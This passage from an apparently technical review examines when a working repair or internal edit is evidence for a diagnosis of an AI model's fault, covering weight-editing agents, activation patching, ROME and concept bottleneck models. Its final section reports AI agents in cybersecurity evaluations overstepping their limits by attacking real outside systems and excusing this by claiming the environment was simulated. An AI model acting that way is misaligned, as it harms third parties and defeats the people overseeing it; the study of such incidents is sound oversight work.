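In other cases, repair and diagnosis are much more closely linked. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied image models that break when they are moved to a new system. For example, the new system might feed the model images with inverted colours, or a conversion program might store some weights in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the model's weights and run the model up to 50 times. It had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the fault and edit the weights. In seven of the eight rounds, it didn't know in advance whether there was a fault.

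The researchers measured a repair by how much of the lost performance it brought back:

recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (score without the fault − score with the fault)

A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8. A language model compared each diagnosis with the true fault before anyone looked at the scores.

| Diagnosis | Runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
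| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

These results differ from those for gene networks because most of the faults had one exact remedy, which would be hard to find by accident. Some networks, for example, had flipped kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image, and the fault rotates this grid by 180 degrees. Rotating it again puts every weight back, but an agent would try this only if it suspected a flip. In one network with this fault, the agent recovered all the lost accuracy. The researchers also tried general remedies, which adjust a model to new images without any diagnosis, and the best of these recovered 19%.

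The standard for success was also stricter for the image models. An edit had to restore a model's answers on a large set of images that the agent had never seen. A treatment in the gene study never had to bring more than three traits into a healthy range, and adjusting one downstream gene was often enough.

Even so, compensating for a fault sometimes worked. When the fault had overwritten a few rows of weights with noise, a script that set unusually large rows to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the loss but didn't restore the original weights. When the fault had reversed the sign of one layer's weights, updating the averages stored in later layers largely made up for it. In models with both inverted colours and a layer in the wrong order, correcting the colours alone could recover 92% to 97%. That counts as a repair even though it leaves a fault behind, as in Dan's robots.

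We learn little from the figure of 0 out of 13 about whether a repair based on the wrong fault would have worked. The agent declared 12 faulted models free of faults, which can only count as a wrong diagnosis under the study's criteria, so in nearly all of the 13 runs it probably had no repair to try. The general remedies are better evidence because they show how rarely a repair succeeded without a diagnosis.

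Li and colleagues also found correct diagnoses that didn't lead to a repair. In one object detector, the fault had erased some of the averages and variances that the network stores from training. The agent recognised this in all three runs, but the original values were gone, and its estimates of them recovered only 59% to 72% of the loss. An overseer shouldn't reject a diagnosis just because the repair falls short.

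This study used clean, artificial faults and only one agent model. Faults in real systems are often messier, and a messy fault may have no exact inverse.

### Matching the repair to the failure

If a successful repair shows what kind of fault occurred, it should work better on failures of that kind than on others. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested this on AI agents. They labelled failures by type and finalised the labels before looking at which repairs worked. They then reran each failed task with different changes, such as a stronger model, written instructions, or a better "harness", the software around a model that passes back error messages and lets it retry.

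| Type of failure | Matching change | Gain over the average of the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or ability | Stronger model | +64.5 points |
| Errors in carrying out the task | Better harness | +9.6 points |
| Not following a procedure | Written instructions | +3.8 points, not statistically significant |

The labels therefore have some predictive value, but it would be risky to infer the type of failure from the repair that worked. The stronger model fixed the most runs in every category, including failures unrelated to ability, so anyone who swapped in a stronger model and saw the task succeed would learn very little about what had gone wrong. In 59.7% of the comparisons, none of the changes worked. The researchers could also label only 56.5% of the failures, so the results may not hold for the rest.

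A successful repair can easily suggest the wrong fault. In one example, a short instruction raised a small model's score on a reading test by 66.2 points. The instruction told the model to "use only the supplied context" and to return the shortest passage that answered the question. Without the instruction, 96.1% of the model's answers already contained the right answer, but the model wrote full sentences and the test accepted only an exact match. The score alone couldn't show which part of the instruction had mattered, so the gain could be mistaken for evidence that the model had been ignoring the text.

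### Repairs with and without a diagnosis

A better test is to compare repairs guided by a diagnosis with repairs made without one. Hegde (2026) did this in *Detection Is Not Enough*, using 1,068 school mathematics problems that a language model had got wrong. The model got 18.5% of them right when it retried with examples chosen to suit a diagnosis of its mistake, and 15.1% when it retried without a diagnosis. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the problems solved after a diagnosis would probably have been solved by retrying without one.

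Hegde also explains why even a correct diagnosis rarely led to a repair. Only 32.9% of the failed solutions contained a false equation. In the others the arithmetic was right, but the model had often misread the question or correctly followed a bad plan. About half of the false equations came in the first step, so only about 16% of the solutions had a correct beginning to build on. For the rest, the model had to start again on a problem it had just failed. The model was LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, so repair rates may be quite different for current models.

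Diagnoses seem to help more with software. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), five coding agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 48.5% of bugs without a supplied diagnosis and 70.9% with one that traced the chain of causes behind the failure. However, the diagnoses drew on the developers' tests, which three of the agents never saw, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

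A capable repairer can also make a supplied diagnosis look better than it is. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes programs that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote for tasks such as playing the video game Seaquest, and that failed when conditions changed. The researchers asked Codex to revise the programs without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that the programs' own checks had missed, and all 92 such failures in two other settings. It may well have worked out the causes by itself. But if the researchers had given it a diagnosis, it would probably have succeeded whether or not the diagnosis was right, so its success would not have been evidence for the diagnosis.

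### When a repair is evidence for a diagnosis

A working repair supports a diagnosis only if the repair would probably have failed had the diagnosis been wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the support:

odds that the diagnosis is right, once the repair works = odds beforehand × P(repair works | diagnosis right) / P(repair works | diagnosis wrong)

In the study of image models, the agent's diagnosis was fully correct in 124 runs and not fully correct in 38, odds of about 3 to 1. Among the repaired models, the figures were 115 and 8, or about 14 to 1, so a working repair was good evidence that the diagnosis was correct. In the gene networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 cured every network whether its diagnosis was right or wrong, so a cure did not change the odds that the diagnosis was right.

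Overall success rates for diagnosis and repair aren't enough to tell whether a working repair means the fault was found. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on diagnosing and fixing cloud services with planted faults. Depending on the agent and the model behind it, 38.1% to 72.6% of the diagnoses were right and 40.4% to 78.5% of the fixes worked. To judge a diagnosis by its fix, an overseer would also need to know how often a fix worked after a wrong diagnosis.

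An overseer who doesn't know these probabilities can still estimate how easily a repair would work under a wrong diagnosis, for example by trying the repairs that rival diagnoses suggest. If several of them work, their success is weak evidence for any one diagnosis. The same caution applies when researchers infer from a successful edit where a language model had stored a fact. Placebo controls like those in ReplayRCA are also necessary, but they rule out only successes that would have occurred without any change, not successes from a change that compensates for the fault, such as treating gene B when gene A is broken.

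When rival diagnoses predict that the same repair will work, the overseer needs an experiment for which they predict different results, even if it repairs nothing. The overseer should work out each diagnosis's prediction before seeing the result, using a simulator if possible, because the models in both Gogleva's and Dan's studies did badly at working out predictions.

A diagnosis should also account for the whole failure. Anyone with a sound copy of the system can plant the supposed fault in it and see whether the same errors appear, much as Abid and colleagues planted shortcuts in image models. In Dan's example, if weak steering were the only fault, planting it alone in sound software should cause all 16 failed missions, but it causes only six. The other ten remain unexplained, even though the software passed every mission after a repair that corrected only the steering.

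## Edits inside a network and what they show

Researchers often change one part of a neural network to see whether its answer changes. If it does, they may conclude that this part was responsible for the answer. As with any repair, the more likely it is that the same edit would also have worked in the wrong place, the weaker this conclusion is.

### Copying activations from one run to another

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching using a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We run the model on that prompt and save the activations of one component, such as a layer. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

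Weight editing changes the model permanently, unlike patching, which affects a single run. The ROME method replaces one fact with another by slightly changing one matrix of weights in one layer. The edited layer then adds a fixed direction to its output whenever its input resembles the subject of the fact, such as the Space Needle.

The developers of ROME chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model can no longer answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back:

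tracing effect = (P with layers restored − P with noise) / (P originally − P with noise)

If restoring a layer brings most of the probability back, the fact seems to be stored around there.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, editing one layer at a time.

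The tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that nearly all the edits worked. On average they achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict. This is also why a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers people usually edit, but editing those layers still worked.

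Hase and colleagues also tried to restore the link between tracing results and editing success by making the editing task more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to recover the right answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

### Random places that work as well

A natural control is to make the same kind of edit in random places. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even this control can mislead.

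Researchers studied Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are components that carry information between words. Following an earlier method, they trained a classifier on each head's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads where it did best. They then edited each head by adding the difference between its average activations for truthful and false answers. This made the model more truthful. The same method worked much less well on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and often had no noticeable effect.

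The researchers calculated the edits from the same activations they used to choose the heads. If a head's activations barely separated truthful from false answers, it was unlikely to be chosen and also likely to get a poor edit. Truthfulness may therefore have seemed to be located in the chosen heads partly because those heads got better edits.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained a small change to only the chosen heads that made truthful answers more probable relative to false ones. They scored the results by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model could not score well with uninformative answers. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing the random sets often worked just as well. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the result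 of training all the heads, and the classifier had not done well on any of those five heads.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of behaviour. Training an edit can add something to a head that was not there before, so it may not be surprising that the edit works in many heads. The chosen heads did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which may mean that they are special in some other way. But monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads requires those heads to be necessary for it, and a successful edit doesn't show that they are.

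### A pathway that normally does nothing

Researchers also patch a single direction within a component's activations, since concepts often correspond to directions. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far the activations extend along it, then

patched activations = original activations + (p in the other run − p in this run)·v

Makelov and colleagues found that this can change the output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Their example is a network that copies a number x using three hidden units:

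H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3

The output depends on the input only through H3. H1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. H2 could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5.

| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
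| Input 1, patched along H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along an equal mix of H1 and H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. In the last row, the difference between the runs comes entirely from H1, but the patch spreads it over H1 and H2, and H2 then changes the output. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the mix of H1 and H2 carries the number.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the language model GPT-2. It seemed to record the order of two names in a sentence, although earlier researchers had found that its layer contributed very little to the task. They also showed that patching a fact along one direction is roughly equivalent to a weight edit like ROME's. This could explain Hase and colleagues' results, because an edit that activates an inactive pathway can work even if the fact isn't stored in that layer.

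To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, applying it to H3 leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the misleading mix. By this measure H3 looks like an illusion, although it is the only unit that matters. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining direction to length 1, but both patches then give 5, so the test still doesn't distinguish H3 from the misleading mix in this network.

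Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the relevant layers made the model switch to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the difference between the two names' scores changed.

The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues say that the copying network can be seen as computing x − x + x, where two of the signals normally cancel. On this view, the patch separates those signals and reveals something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible that so many layers would contain signals that cancel perfectly.

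An overseer diagnosing a mistake doesn't need to settle this, because H2 is zero for every input and so can't explain why one input gave a wrong answer and another didn't.

### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is designed so that people know where to make the edit. Its first stage predicts concepts such as "hooked beak" and "red wing" from a picture of a bird, and its second stage uses only those predictions to name the bird. If a prediction is wrong, a person can correct it and run the second stage again.

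In principle this shows where the error was. If correcting "hooked beak" corrects the species, the model had misread the beak. If every concept is right and the species is still wrong, either the second stage is at fault or the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

The reasoning fails if the concept values carry extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a model that sorts clothes gives most T-shirts a value of 0.91 for "top" and most pullovers 0.97. Both values mean "this is a top", but the second stage can use the difference to tell T-shirts from pullovers.

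*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a large drop in accuracy when a model's predicted concepts were corrected. The dataset has ten types of clothing but only eight concepts, and T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concepts. A model given the true concepts was therefore only 60% accurate. An ordinary concept bottleneck model, which predicted the concepts itself, was 91% accurate. Correcting its concepts lowered its accuracy to about 60%, because each correction replaced a value that carried extra information with a standard high or low value.

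The right answer became wrong after a true correction because the model had never relied on the concepts alone, though an observer might suspect the correction or the second stage.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each of a model's internal values for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They measured leakage by how much these values reduce uncertainty about other facts in the picture, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the values removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours of the wall and floor, which were relevant to the task, and 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to it.

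### What it costs to remove leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues reduce leakage by specifying which concepts can affect which answers, so that "shoes", for example, can't help to identify a shirt. Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise values that can't be predicted from their concepts. The table shows the results, with Almudévar and colleagues' method at its strongest penalty.

| Method and pictures | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
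|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalampalikis and colleagues, clothing | 30 points | 0 points | 90% | 57% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, generated shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, small photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as a model's accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. A model that scores below 60% on the clothing task therefore counts as having no leakage, even if its values contain extra information. Almudévar and colleagues' measure doesn't have this problem. By that measure, their penalty works much better on generated pictures than on photographs.

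The concepts never contained enough information for the higher scores, so the loss of accuracy isn't necessarily a defect. A separate channel for information that the concepts lack can recover it. With such a channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues' model was 92% accurate on the clothing, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy. But nobody can read or correct what passes through the extra channel, so errors that arise there remain unexplained.

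In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that limiting the information in the concepts doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a standard set of bird photographs, penalizing this information improved species accuracy for every type of model they tried, by up to nearly five percentage points. Results on a set of animal photographs were mixed.

An overseer can also test for leakage by deliberately making the concepts wrong. If a model relies on its concepts, true values should help it and false ones should hurt it. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, ran this test on three types of model. When they made all the concepts wrong, accuracy fell less for a model that represents each concept with many numbers than for one trained to keep the evidence for each concept together. This suggests that the first model's answers depended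 less on the concepts, although they trained each model only once. In one example, they covered parts of a hummingbird that the concepts describe. Two of the four concepts shown became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

Even true corrections can make an answer worse if a person corrects only some of the concepts. Suppose a model answers "water bird" whenever

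2·(webbed feet) + 2·(long beak) − 1

is above 0. A bird has webbed feet and a short beak, but the model detects a long beak and no webbed feet. The two errors cancel, the score is +1, and the answer is right. Correcting only the beak lowers the score to −1 and makes the answer wrong. Correcting the feet as well brings it back to +1.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues measured how often this kind of harm occurs. They trained models to recognise 200 bird species from 50 concepts and a set of unlabelled values that could carry other information. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and checked the model's average loss after each correction.

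An earlier remedy trains the model to do well once every concept is correct. This worked when all the concepts had been corrected, but in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any correction that increases the loss, and the figure fell to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The remaining 51.4% includes even tiny increases, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. The average size of the worst increase fell by 92.6%. But these are averages over many pictures, so a correction that looks harmless overall may still make the answer wrong for a particular bird.

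Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what the task needed. Verghese and colleagues explain that the second stage learns from combinations of concepts and unlabelled values, including some with wrong concepts. Correcting a concept leaves the unlabelled values unchanged, which may create a combination that the second stage never learned to handle. In that case, its answer is weak evidence about whether the original concept caused the error.

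### A multiplication feature

The most promising example of an internal correction comes from Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They studied Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B as it solved arithmetic problems step by step. They replaced some of its layers with substitutes that do approximately the same computation using features that are easier to interpret. For each step, they drew a graph of which features had influenced the result.

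Given one wrong and one right arithmetic step, a classifier trained on these graphs gave the wrong one the higher error score about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method.

One of the problems was 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7, and reached 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. They set that feature to zero and ran the model again from just before the mistake. The model now added 14 and 7, multiplied the result by 7, and got the right answer, 147.

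This is better evidence than the patch through H2, because the feature was strongly active when the model made the mistake and probably helped produce the premature multiplication. But after the first step the problem was 7 × (14 + 7), which contains only one multiplication and one addition, so if we stop the model from multiplying, the obvious thing left is to add. The edit could therefore have worked whatever had gone wrong earlier. For example, the model may have misread the brackets and activated the multiplication feature as a result.

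Zhao and colleagues describe one other correction. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 and then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. When they strengthened a multiplication feature, it calculated −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

Two successes show that such corrections are possible, but not how often they work. The researchers had labelled about 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps, so they had many more cases to try. They call the work a proof of concept and report no control edits. Suppressing other equally active features would test whether this feature in particular mattered. Suppressing this feature when the model should multiply would test whether the edit repairs the order of operations or just discourages multiplication. Another useful test would be whether high activity in this feature predicts the same mistake in new problems.

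### Undoing a fault and bypassing it

The copying network shows how an edit can bypass a fault. Suppose a fault halves the weight leading into H3, so that H3 = 0.5·x. The network then outputs 2 for an input of 4.

| Edit | Output for 4 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Set H2 to 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Set H2 to a quarter of the input | 4 | 10 |
| Restore the weight into H3 | 4 | 10 |

Trying another input shows that setting H2 to 1 doesn't fix the fault. Setting H2 to a quarter of the input doesn't fix it either, but trying other inputs won't reveal this because the edit corrects every output. A trained edit like Wang and Veitch's could work the same way.

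We can distinguish the last two edits by patching in the opposite direction, copying a value from the failed run into a sound network. On an input of 4, the faulty network has H3 at 2 and H2 at 0. Setting H3 to 2 in the sound network changes its output from 4 to 2, which reproduces the error. Setting H2 to 0 changes nothing, because H2 is already 0 there. The error therefore passed through H3, even though an edit to H2 can correct it.

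An overseer without a sound network to compare with can use a similar input that the model handles correctly. In the arithmetic example, the overseer would copy the multiplication feature's high activity into a problem of the same form that the model gets right. If the model then multiplied too early, the feature would be enough to cause the mistake. To find out why the feature was so active, the overseer would have to repeat the test on earlier parts of the network, such as those that track the brackets.

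A bypass also leaves the fault in place for anything else that depends on the same part. If a second output used H3, it would still be wrong after either edit to H2, but restoring the weight would correct it. Language models may show the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues note that editing one fact often fails to change other facts that follow from it. If an edited model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still gives directions to it through Paris, the edit has changed one answer but not what the model relies on elsewhere.

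## An oversight case: why AI agents attacked real systems

AI agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, so someone investigating a failure can start from the agent's stated reason. In July 2026, Anthropic accepted such a reason as the explanation for several serious failures. By September, it had tested that explanation by editing records of the runs and had withdrawn it.

The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the resulting attacks on 30 July. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly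 the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a third party's system.

According to the July account, the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The evidence was that the models regularly called the internet simulated in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew this explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

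### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have attacked less when it had better reason to think it wasn't in one. Anthropic tested this by resampling edited transcripts. Researchers cut each transcript just before a chosen action, changed the last thing the model had seen or inserted a new turn, and let the model continue for five turns. In replays of more than one turn, another Claude model simulated the outside systems. An automated grader recorded whether the model took the chosen action.

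One cut came at action 67 of 1,881, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The edits added details, such as security certificates, that made the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake. When the details pointed to a real system, the model noted in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with either kind of edit or with none. At action 58, before the model had done anything harmful, it acted outside the practice environment in 74% to 89% of replays, and the edits again made no clear difference.

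We can work out what the July explanation predicts. Suppose the model acts only when its reasoning treats the target as simulated. Without an edit, 89% of replays were like that and about 45% led to action, so the belief would lead to action about half the time (45/89 = 0.51). With signs of a real system, only 12% were like that, so the expected share of replays that led to action is

0.51 × 12% = 6%

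The actual share was still about 45%, so the stated belief can't be the whole cause.

It could still be part of the cause. A model can write that a target might be real while treating a simulation as far more likely. At the end of these replays, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged this in 17% of replays with signs of a real system and 10% of unedited replays, and the error bars overlap. So the edits changed what the model wrote about its target much more than what it said about the consequences.

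The timing also counts against the July explanation. Researchers paused the original run at many points and asked the model about real-world effects. The rate at which it acknowledged them peaked at about 88% shortly after it committed to publishing the package, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The model was most certain that it was in a simulation long after it had made the plan, so that certainty can't be why it chose the plan, though it may have kept the attack going.

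The belief needs explaining too, because the model could read the evidence correctly. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the attack to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it continues a task even when this could cause harm.

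### Edits that stopped the attack

Two other edits did change Mythos 5's behavior. One added a line to a system's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In replays with this edit, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The other edit was a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope and telling it not to interact with any others. The message's effect depended on how recently the model had received it.

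| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Both edits are repairs. The original instructions never said which systems were in scope, so anyone running such an exercise should probably add the reminder. But the reminder's success doesn't show why the model attacked, because a firm reminder would probably stop both a model that had misread the evidence and one that had read it correctly and gone ahead anyway.

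The fall from 90% to 40% is more informative, because rival diagnoses predict different results. If Mythos 5 had only lacked information about the scope, the reminder should have worked just as well three turns earlier, since it was still in the text the model was reading. Anthropic suggests a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something mainly because it is already doing it, so that a few turns of its own activity can override an instruction. Researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied closely and suspect that momentum also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

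The experiment doesn't isolate momentum, though. Moving the reminder back adds turns in which the model continued the attack, but it also puts more text between the reminder and the decision. A useful control would put three turns of harmless, unrelated work after the reminder. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, momentum would be the better explanation. If it stopped only 40% of the time, the model may give less weight to older instructions.

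Momentum can't explain how an attack begins, or why some models stop when others with the same history don't. When researchers replayed the transcript from action 67, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in 100%. The triggering causes were the same each time, so the structuring cause must lie partly in how training had shaped Mythos 5. The comparison isn't quite even, because only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work.

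### What replays can't settle

Anthropic lists several limits of its replays. Inserted text and simulated replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, which may make the model behave unusually. A replay also keeps everything before the cut, so the model may only be continuing harmful behaviour already in the transcript. Because the graders were automated, comparisons between edits are more reliable than the absolute rates.

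Running a simulated exercise from the beginning avoids the problem of the earlier transcript. Anthropic built exercises with no solution within their stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The history of the original incident therefore wasn't necessary for this behavior.

These runs also provide the best remaining evidence for the July explanation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated something as fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. The belief may be necessary for the attack, or the model may produce it whenever it is about to attack, and the runs can't distinguish these possibilities. The environment really was simulated, so the model was also right that something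 was fake.

### Two models that responded to other edits

The research model and Opus 4.7 had also attacked real systems, but their behaviour depended on different things. The research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. It stopped later, when it recognised the name of a real company. Opus 4.7 recognised from the start that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

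| Model | Edit | Continued before the edit | Continued after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | about 45% | about 45% |
| Research model | The real company's name made fictitious | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning made to begin by stating that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
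| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

For the research model, the stated belief does seem to matter. It always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement said the internet was simulated. It stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral opening and 5.5% with no insertion, which suggests that inserting text by itself accounts for only a small part of the effect.

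Recognising a real company was necessary for the research model to stop, but rarely sufficient. The model never stopped when the company's name was fictitious, so recognition passes the but-for test as an explanation. But with the real name in place, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic accepts that the original stop may have been luck.

Another edit gave the research model permission to abandon the task without penalty if its environment had failed. With that permission, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August and has studied less closely, fits this result. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise it could no longer complete, but the command to quit didn't work, and it then attacked a third party. Having no working way to quit probably contributed to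 both attacks, though it doesn't explain why either model considered attacking a stranger's system an acceptable alternative.

The record of a long-established business could change little for Opus 4.7, because the model already described the company as real in 89% of its answers. Permission mattered instead. After the notice, nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything or trying to get past security.

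Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had believed it had permission to attack. But when researchers asked who had granted the permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. Only 1.5% of replays included reasoning about ownership or authorisation. Opus 4.7 may have had no settled belief about permission until somebody asked. If so, its failure to check explains the attacks better than a mistaken belief does.

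### Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers and written reasoning may not reflect what it represents internally, so Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Another tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. Where the reasoning called the environment simulated, this tool detected activations associated with words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in the text, versus 8.2% in a matched comparison.

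Anthropic calls this evidence weak and, on its own, inconclusive. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain made-up details, and single words are hard to interpret. The tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but those answers were arguments that the environment was simulated, so the description may only summarise the text. "This is real" may describe the web page the model had just opened, which was real. It would help to know how often the tool gives the same description when the page is simulated.

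### Looking for a cause in training

The edits to transcripts didn't explain why Mythos 5 was so prone to this behaviour, and Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Researchers looked at reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for its results. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's practice runs early in this stage to 2.0% late in it. The rate should have risen if the rewards had directly encouraged such reasoning.

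In about 0.025% of practice runs, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. The websites in these tasks were indeed mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was worse than other models that also trained in simulations.

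The most direct test used a second model, Mythos 5. While developing it, Anthropic had removed some practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, because it had little evidence that they helped and worried that they made the model lazy. For the later test, researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. They then scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

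| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Partly trained | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Trained with more of these tasks | 2.8 |

The extra tasks reduce biased reasoning, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the earlier ones out. But this repair is made in training and, like the treatment of gene B, may compensate for a fault elsewhere. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also had worse average scores for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of the simulated exercises, against 82% for Mythos 5. So biased reasoning, at least as measured here, can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved differently.

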